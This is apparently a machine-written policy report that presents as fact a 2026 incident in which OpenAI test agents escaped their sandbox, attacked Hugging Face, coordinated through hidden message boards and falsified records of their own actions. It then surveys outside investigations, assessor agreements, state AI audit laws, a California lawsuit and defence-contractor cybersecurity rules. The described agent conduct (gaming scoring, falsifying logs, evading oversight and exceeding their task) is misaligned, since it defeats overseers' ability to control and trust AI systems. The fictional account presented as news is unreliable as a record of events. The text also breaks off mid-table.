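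The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. A flaw in the test made many of their tasks impossible to pass without cheating. Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained falsifications, all small. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber filters OpenAI had switched off for the test.

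OpenAI had warned of this kind of failure in its framework, saying that a model with High cyber capability that could also act independently for long periods might get past sandboxes (sealed test environments) and monitoring. The company could then lose its ability to track and control every other risk. It also listed arguments it might use to show that a *misaligned* model, one that pursues aims its developer doesn't want, would still be unable to cause severe harm. For example, the model might reliably follow instructions, oversight might catch and stop harmful actions, or the system might give the model no way to carry them out.

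None of those three arguments would have held for the July test. Agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. They communicated through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and nobody stopped the attack before it reached another company's systems.

This doesn't establish that OpenAI broke its framework. The damage was far below the framework's definition of severe harm. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", and it could argue that a test isn't a deployment, even with tens of thousands of agents. The framework also calls for staff to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker might get around refusals. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it means OpenAI runs the model in its most dangerous form before deciding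 which safeguards it needs.

The incident is therefore stronger evidence that the framework was inadequate than that OpenAI failed to comply with it. Outside tests like those on GPT-5 would probably not have revealed the problem either, because they measured what a model could do, and the problem arose from many copies acting together on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, the month it published the playbook and the governance framework. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that AI developers could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments.

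### Six days on site

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They agreed terms on 29 July and began a two-day visit that evening. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all, and they published their report on 26 August. As usual, METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

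The team could investigate seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The two sides agreed to leave out everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. The report explains what the agents did but does not assess OpenAI's compliance.

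OpenAI also chose the look-back period, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to the system the agents later used to communicate, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. The investigators' evidence supported the reason for the end date, and Hugging Face had independently reported cutting off the agents that day. Checking the reason for the start date was outside the investigators' remit. Outsiders like Hugging Face rarely witness events inside a developer, so an investigator has little to compare the developer's account with.

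In late July, METR had described what a full investigation would involve, including tracing the behaviour to its causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI were spent on the narrower kind of inquiry.

Even so, the return visits made a large difference. At first, the team had only about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, the team received 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The team then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each one, and concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over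 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

A random check like this is powerful because the company can't know which messages the investigators will pick. If missing agents had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of theirs. But the check depends on the copy of the message board being complete, and OpenAI supplied that copy. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered it much, but couldn't rule this out.

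The volume of material was harder to handle. To read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in six days, each investigator would have had to read about 72 a day, and many were millions of words or word fragments long. So they delegated much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and often interpreted the agents' behavior too charitably. They noticed no deliberate lies, but weren't confident that they would have. They also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had made unavailable to its own researchers too.

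Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, cites this reliance on AI as a reason to consider the study incomplete. That is fair, and the investigators were open about it, but they argue that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI. More time would have helped. So would a capable model from another company, because it would have had less in common with the agents under investigation.

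OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report contained more than a hundred. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether anything important was missing without explanation, and they said that nothing was. They also disclosed that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. They would have had less reason to worry if they had a legal right of access.

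### A separate test of the monitoring

METR and Redwood had a second engagement, which overlapped with the investigation but had a different purpose. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested an arrangement for examining OpenAI's internal monitoring from inside the company. According to CNA, they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building.

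The two researchers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. They gave the company a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed, though METR had been able to do so in some earlier work. The researchers expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

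OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's word for it. Verifying the fixes should be much quicker than finding the vulnerabilities was, because the reviewers already know where to look. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so it may also have changed a good deal since.

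The pilot examined how well a safeguard worked, one of the questions the incident investigation had left out. It still did not determine whether better monitoring would have stopped the July attack, or whether OpenAI had met its own framework's requirements.

### A pledge, then three dismissals

On 12 September, the day Anthropic's chief executive promised to bring in embedded evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same and promised its evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Employees can follow up a suspicion by checking the records they can reach or asking a colleague, so the phrase suggested much broader access than in either summer engagement.

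About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigators.

Korbak and Balesni both linked their dismissals to contact with evaluators. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said that the company had given him no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for spending months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had accused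 him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further detail about what the employees had done. It also said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had published, including one to keep working with those evaluators.

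The public evidence isn't enough to show which account is right, and the two may conflict less than they seem to. An employee could share something with an evaluator because he believed it was part of his job, and still break a confidentiality rule. OpenAI may also have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing the details.

The effect on future audits depends only partly on who is right. An assessor who is new to a company relies on its staff to tell her which records exist and which are misleading. If employees think that OpenAI dismissed a colleague for talking to METR, and don't know what he said wrong, their safest course is to say as little as possible. In the incentive condition q·r·d·F > c, this lowers d, the chance that an auditor who does arrive will detect a breach. A clear written rule on what staff may tell assessors would reduce the damage, even if OpenAI never explained the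 three cases.

### Four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for the first phase of its programme. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, a research lab that will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire, which specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table combines the terms that Mowshowitz quotes from the announcements with details from Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A dash marks a term that appears in none of these three sources.

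| Assessor | Question | Access | Duration | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI's safeguards detect it? | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Four months, with a team of six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, and Apollo can explain the effect |
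| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its tests and monitors missed? | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records, all from that run | – | – | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's tests of alignment after training? | Selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Findings, but nothing about models used only internally |
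| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal about problems during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | – | Works with OpenAI's researchers, the main audience for its findings | Findings as the work proceeds |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and whatever earns a good score is strengthened. This stage could produce the kind of behaviour seen in the July agents, which chased a score by illegitimate means, so METR's question is well chosen. METR can also set its own priorities within the run. OpenAI tentatively agreed to a second METR assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, but the two had not yet settled its scope.

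The restriction on Transluce matters because OpenAI had never meant to release the model behind most of the July attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on public models and badly on a model like that one, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

Goodfire's work is closer to technical help than to an audit, because its findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, though such a history would be odd for a firm whose main task was to judge OpenAI's honesty.

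Apollo has the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are specific enough that an assessor could reject them, but much will still depend on definitions. For example, the July agents falsified records during a test, so the claim about internal use could still hold even if everyone agreed that this was subversion.

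Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs. If the logs were inconclusive, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, and if OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, though several reported refusals would give readers some reason to suspect bad news. The process depends on the engineer speaking to Apollo, and OpenAI decides which staff can do so freely.

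These publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can't have a finding removed merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

### Short of an employee's access

Critics mostly compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scope and that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also approve the individual members of an assessor's team in many cases. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

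All three dismissed employees objected too. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to walk it back quietly. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left, and that he had asked colleagues why they needed to after what Altman had promised. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but anyone can compare the terms they criticize with the pledge.

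OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI has reason to be cautious, because evaluators may work with its competitors and could take trade secrets with them.

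The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI might start with short pilots, but the pilots still aren't equivalent to what Altman promised. Even without an industry standard, people know roughly what access an employee has. A month earlier, Anthropic had given METR staff company computers and nearly the same access as its own risk teams, so a leading developer could evidently offer more. Fear of leaks also doesn't explain why the questions are so narrow. An assessor wouldn't need to learn how a model was trained to check whether OpenAI had finished its Safeguards Report before releasing the model.

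The programme most clearly lacks that kind of check. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the four agreements and considers the assessors good choices, notes that none of them will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors may discover that a safeguard is weak, which would be some evidence about adequacy. But nobody is assigned to go through the framework's requirements and establish whether the Safety Advisory Group received the right reports, what it recommended and whether the leadership agreed. OpenAI's declaration that it complies with the Preparedness Framework would remain unchecked even if all four assessors did excellent work.

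OpenAI announced the agreements the same week California sued it over incidents including the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. They may well, because the Accord calls for an outside assessment of whether controls are working as intended, and Apollo will test whether some of OpenAI's controls do. OpenAI can therefore satisfy the Accord and still fall short of what Altman promised two and a half weeks before signing it.

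The assessors had not had time to produce much by the end of November, and Mowshowitz mentioned no published findings from them when he wrote that month. If the work began when OpenAI signed the agreements, Transluce's six weeks would end around 28 December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. The terms OpenAI offers for METR's monitoring assessment and Transluce's second visit will be an earlier test of its promise to deepen access.

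## Laws that require publication first and audits later

None of OpenAI's outside assessors will check whether the company follows its own framework. Since January 2026, though, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. In the EU, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Only Illinois requires outside audits of a company's compliance, and they don't start until 2028.

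| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a large developer publishes | A framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Much the same, plus the audit report | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these help to manage serious risks |
| Penalty for false or misleading statements | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | For misleading regulators, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
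| Independent check | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in January 2028 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Look-back period | – | – | Not stated | None; the tests concern each model |
| Standard for the check | – | – | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | "Adequately qualified" evaluators |
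| Who sees the result | – | – | The public and the state, both with redactions | The EU's AI Office |

### What California can enforce

SB 53 mainly covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), each company must publish a framework that explains how it sets risk thresholds, reduces risks, protects unreleased models from theft and handles the dangers of using models internally. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so readers can at least see the company's stated reason for dropping a rule.

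Companies must also describe how they approach "using third parties" to assess risks, and say how much outside evaluators helped assess each new model. As with the Seoul pledge, a company can meet these requirements by saying that no outsider took part. Every three months or so, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The company writes these summaries itself, and the public can't see them.

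The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the company manages it, and about whether the company follows its framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its filters for dangerous requests are working, unaware that they failed months ago. The company spoke in good faith, but the exemption applies only if it was also reasonable to say this without checking. The example is realistic, since Anthropic's filters had an eleven-month gap. The prohibition encourages companies to check before they speak, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague statements, which are harder to prove false.

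Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company that the law fully covers takes in that much revenue in less than a day. The Attorney General can easily see that a company hasn't published a framework, but needs an incident, an informant or a subpoena to find out that it released a model before finishing its tests.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or their managers. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the provision doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. A former OpenAI researcher said that the company had fired him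 for talking to METR, and an employee in that position probably couldn't rely on this protection.

Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It's therefore doubtful whether OpenAI had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, although hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part.

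### The audit California dropped

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for its September hearing, lists the audits first among the provisions removed or narrowed to address opponents' concerns. The changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

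These changes reinforce one another. Suppose a false statement has a 10% chance of coming to light without audits and a 50% chance with them. Under the earlier version, a company that lied after 2030 would have faced an expected penalty of up to $5 million (50% of $10 million). Under the law as passed, it faces up to $100,000 (10% of $1 million), one-fiftieth as much. Most large companies would probably worry more about their reputations than about either sum, but the damage to their reputations also depends on somebody discovering the lie.

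The committee's analysis doesn't explain why opponents objected to the audits in particular. The bill's drafters had reason to be cautious, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, the year before. Anthropic supported the narrower bill, but two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't require audits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini compares it with the California and Illinois laws and describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first in any US state's AI law.

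### Europe tests the model

Under the EU's Code, published in July 2025, signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models. They also have independent outsiders evaluate a model, unless it is at least as safe as one they have already shown to be safe enough, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but a company whose terms deter them may qualify more easily.

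These evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. They don't establish whether the company kept its promises, so their work is closer to what outsiders did for GPT-5 than to a compliance review. But the EU has stronger powers to follow up. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine companies much more than an American state can under these laws, up to €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

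### What an Illinois auditor must do

Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The act copies much of SB 53, including the prohibition on false statements and the exemption to it, and also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

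The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes under the Act. The company can require her to read these versions on its premises and can restrict her notes. In her report, she must say whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess its internal controls in detail. She must also explain her methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

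The company must publish the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The White House Accord, by contrast, doesn't require publication. Before publishing, the company can redact trade secrets and anything that might compromise security, but it must describe in general terms what kind of material it removed and why. The state agency and the Attorney General can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows the same redactions in their copy. Officials may therefore see no more detail than the public does unless they use other legal powers.

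The audit is a compliance review, so a company with a weak framework could get an excellent report. The Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier AI. The Act also doesn't specify limited or reasonable assurance, or any of the AI Assurance Levels, so two auditors could meet the requirement with very different amounts of testing.

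The penalty is for not having an audit, and a bad report doesn't trigger it. But a developer that breaks its own framework commits a separate violation, so an audit report that finds material deviations would give the Attorney General much of the evidence needed to sue.

The terms of the audit changed a good deal in eight days. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 19 May, whose audit terms passed into law, differ as follows:

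| Term | 11 May | 19 May and the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| What the auditor reports | Any noncompliance she identifies | Whether the company "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| Redactions in the state's copy | Only those that federal law requires | Also trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety |
| Auditor's competence | No specific requirement | Demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on frontier AI safety |
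| Auditor's independence | Must be a third party | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result |
| Deadline for publication | None | 30 days after the company receives the report |

The legislature delayed the audit and reduced what the auditor has to report, but it also made the auditor more likely to be competent and independent. The reporting change matters because small failures can add up. If a company finished five safety tests a few days late, the auditor could decide that none of the delays was material and omit them all, although together they might show that the company routinely releases models before testing is complete. The earlier draft would have required the auditor to list them. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, which has also been a problem in pollution control.

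### Which conduct the first audit can reach

The Act doesn't set a look-back period, but its dates and definitions limit what the first auditor can examine. The auditor checks compliance with the requirements of one section of the Act, and a company can't violate a requirement before it takes effect.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to have a framework and comply with it starts a year later, on the same day as the audit duty. The section's other rules have no separate starting date, so on the plain text they apply from 2027. These include the requirements for transparency reports for new models and regular summaries of internal risks, and the ban on false statements. Lawyers disagree about when the transparency reports start. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) gives 2028 for these too, while Wilson Sonsini places only the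 framework and audit provisions in 2028.

| Conduct | Illinois duty at the time | Could the first audit cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model in 2026 in breach of the company's framework | None | No, except as background |
| Breaking the framework in 2027 without saying anything about compliance | None | No |
| Falsely saying in 2027 that it follows its framework | Not to make false statements | Yes, if the audit covers 2027 |
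| Publishing no transparency report with a new model in 2027 | To publish one, on the plain text | Yes, if the audit covers 2027 |
| Breaking the framework in 2028 | To comply with it | Yes, if the audit covers that part of the year |

Auditors can use the false-statement rule to examine some earlier conduct. If a company states in 2027 that it tests every model before release, an auditor has to check whether it did so to judge the statement. A company that made no such statement would avoid the check, so the rule might encourage companies to say less that year. A company might also argue that "its" framework means the one required from 2028, and that earlier statements about compliance don't count.

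The Act does not require the first audit to cover 2027. The company and its auditor could agree that the period it covers starts on 1 January 2028, and a company with something to hide would prefer this. In the earlier condition q·r·d·F > c, the law makes q, the chance that an audit takes place, close to 1. But r, the chance that the audit covers what the company is doing now, is zero for almost everything in 2026 and may well be zero for 2027.

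The auditor can still examine some effects of earlier decisions. If a company released a model in 2026 and still offers it in 2028, she can check whether the safeguards required by its framework are in place then. But she would have no duty to determine whether the company had finished its tests before the release. Some of the evidence should survive, because SB 53 requires companies to keep anything they redact from their published documents for five years. Material redacted in 2026 must therefore still exist in 2028, though the audit needn't cover it.

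The first audit report could also come late. A developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028, but the Act doesn't say when in the year, or when the auditor must finish. If a company hired an auditor in December 2028 and received the report at the end of April 2029, it could wait until the end of May to publish. SB 53 would have been in force for almost three and a half years by then.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since the largest developers operate in all of them. If so, people everywhere will learn from one state's audit whether these companies follow their frameworks, but they will learn little about whether the companies did so in the first two years that California required it.

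### Finding auditors, and a possible federal law

Two California measures from 2026 address who would do the checking. SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations and AB 1405 with a register of AI auditors. A register can make it easier to identify auditors and compare their records, which would help answer the objection to the Accord that anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. But a register alone doesn't give developers a reason to hire one. In Illinois, the difficulty is instead finding auditors, because several companies will need people with rare expertise at about the same time. If those auditors are registered and accountable somewhere by 2028, the Illinois audits should be more credible.

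Federal law could change the requirements again. In Illinois, a developer can choose to comply with an officially designated federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law also requires substantially equivalent audits. The 11 May draft required only equivalent incident reporting, so this is one place where the legislature strengthened the audit requirement. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, this condition would apply to it. However, Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

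### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The case is the best test so far of whether the threat of penalties for misleading the public can replace an audit.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its caption, neither of which is SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is the state's public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. A breach of SB 53 could support the claim that OpenAI acted unlawfully, but the state can also win by proving that the company's practices were unfair or deceptive.

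In the opening paragraphs, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. He calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. These allegations concern OpenAI's general assurances and testing practices, not its compliance with a particular provision of the Preparedness Framework.

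There are good legal reasons to bring the case under the Unfair Competition Law. A breach of OpenAI's framework would be hard to prove because the framework leaves many decisions to the company's judgement, including what counts as sufficient protection. SB 53 also excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law generally requires the state to show only that the public was likely to be misled, whatever the company believed.

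International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Bonta writes in the complaint that the company has disclosed to his office more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during testing. If the court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would together pay $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. For OpenAI, the court orders and the loss of profits probably matter more than the penalties.

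OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent report and the company's stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the Attorney General. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company had also called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments.

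No court has ruled on the allegations. Whether or not Bonta wins, the case began with an event that OpenAI couldn't have kept secret. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. If the agents had damaged nothing outside OpenAI, the Attorney General might never have had reason to compare the company's assurances with its practices. An annual auditor could ask to see the monitoring records without waiting for a victim to come forward.

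The state has also found it hard to get information. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) relays his claims in the complaint that OpenAI had responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI hasn't been transparent. These are one side's claims, but if they are accurate, Bonta couldn't get in about two months, even with a subpoena, information that an Illinois auditor will routinely have a right to see.

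An auditor can report that oversight was poor, but the court hearing the lawsuit can also order OpenAI to improve it and punish the company if it doesn't. The court could even appoint a monitor or require outside assessments, imposing on OpenAI the kind of outside scrutiny that the legislature removed from SB 53 for all companies. The prospect of more lawsuits should also make other developers more careful about what they promise, especially when they already know that a claim is false. It helps least when nobody at the company has checked whether the claim is true.

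### Transparency first, or audits from the start

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives the fullest defence of California's approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government learns from that evidence before deciding what to require. The governor's expert group had outlined the same approach in 2025, after the veto of SB 1047.

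Events since then support part of this argument. If a legislature had written required safety tests into law in 2023, it would probably have designed them for chatbots that answer one user at a time. Those tests would have missed the danger of hundreds of agents secretly coordinating an attack. A company can change a flexible framework as soon as it learns about a new danger.

Ziosi and her co-authors think disclosure isn't enough, as their title suggests. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and to make sure the government learns of serious incidents. They assign government bodies the job of verifying companies' claims, but SB 53 gives those bodies no right to inspect a company and no auditor to rely on. The authors' later careers also show how few people do this work. One has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California office that receives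 the companies' reports.

The case for audits from the start is that a legal duty has little force if nobody can tell when a company breaks it. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published the framework that SB 53 requires, but they can seldom check whether the company follows it unless a breach is as visible as xAI's was. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a wider move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

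Immature standards are a better reason to postpone judging whether a company's framework is adequate than to postpone checking whether the company follows it. Nobody yet knows how to prove that safeguards will hold against a highly capable model. But existing methods are enough to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, finished them before the release and reported the results accurately. A legislature can require these checks without dictating the tests, as the Illinois Act does by leaving the technical content to the companies' own frameworks.

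A shortage of competent auditors is a stronger reason for delay. If Illinois had required audits in 2027, companies might have had to choose between a few overstretched specialists and accounting firms that knew little about AI. The public would have learned almost nothing from a pass given by an auditor who didn't know what to look for, and companies would still have advertised it. The extra year gives the profession some time to grow.

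A legislature can delay audits without leaving companies' earlier conduct unchecked. It could start audits in 2028 and have the first one cover the previous two years, as long as companies had to comply with their frameworks and keep records from 2026. California created a duty to comply from 2026 but no auditor, while Illinois created an auditor but started the duty on the same day as the audits. If Illinois amended its Act so that the first audit also checked compliance with the frameworks companies published under California's SB 53, developers would have a reason to follow them now.

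## Cybersecurity self-assessments by US defence contractors

Illinois's first audits of AI developers are due in 2028. US defence contractors began a similar move from self-assessment to outside audits much earlier. Since 2016, the Pentagon has required them to protect sensitive information by following a published list of security measures, and it has mostly relied on their own statements that they comply. Outside certification was due to become a condition of many contracts on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that requirement on 13 July 2026, and the suspension was still in force in late November.

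NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lists 110 requirements, such as multi-factor authentication (logging in with a second proof of identity besides a password). It protects *controlled unclassified information* (CUI), which isn't secret but which companies must safeguard under law or government policy. Engineering drawings for military equipment are a typical example. A shorter list of 15 requirements covers more routine contract information. About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

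### Ten years of declarations

At first, a contractor declared its compliance simply by accepting a contract that required it. In 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that contractors weren't consistently meeting the requirements. The department responded by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme to verify compliance. The department also began requiring contractors to score themselves against the requirements and file the scores in a government database.

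| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Contractors must meet the 110 requirements |
| 2019 | The inspector general finds inconsistent compliance |
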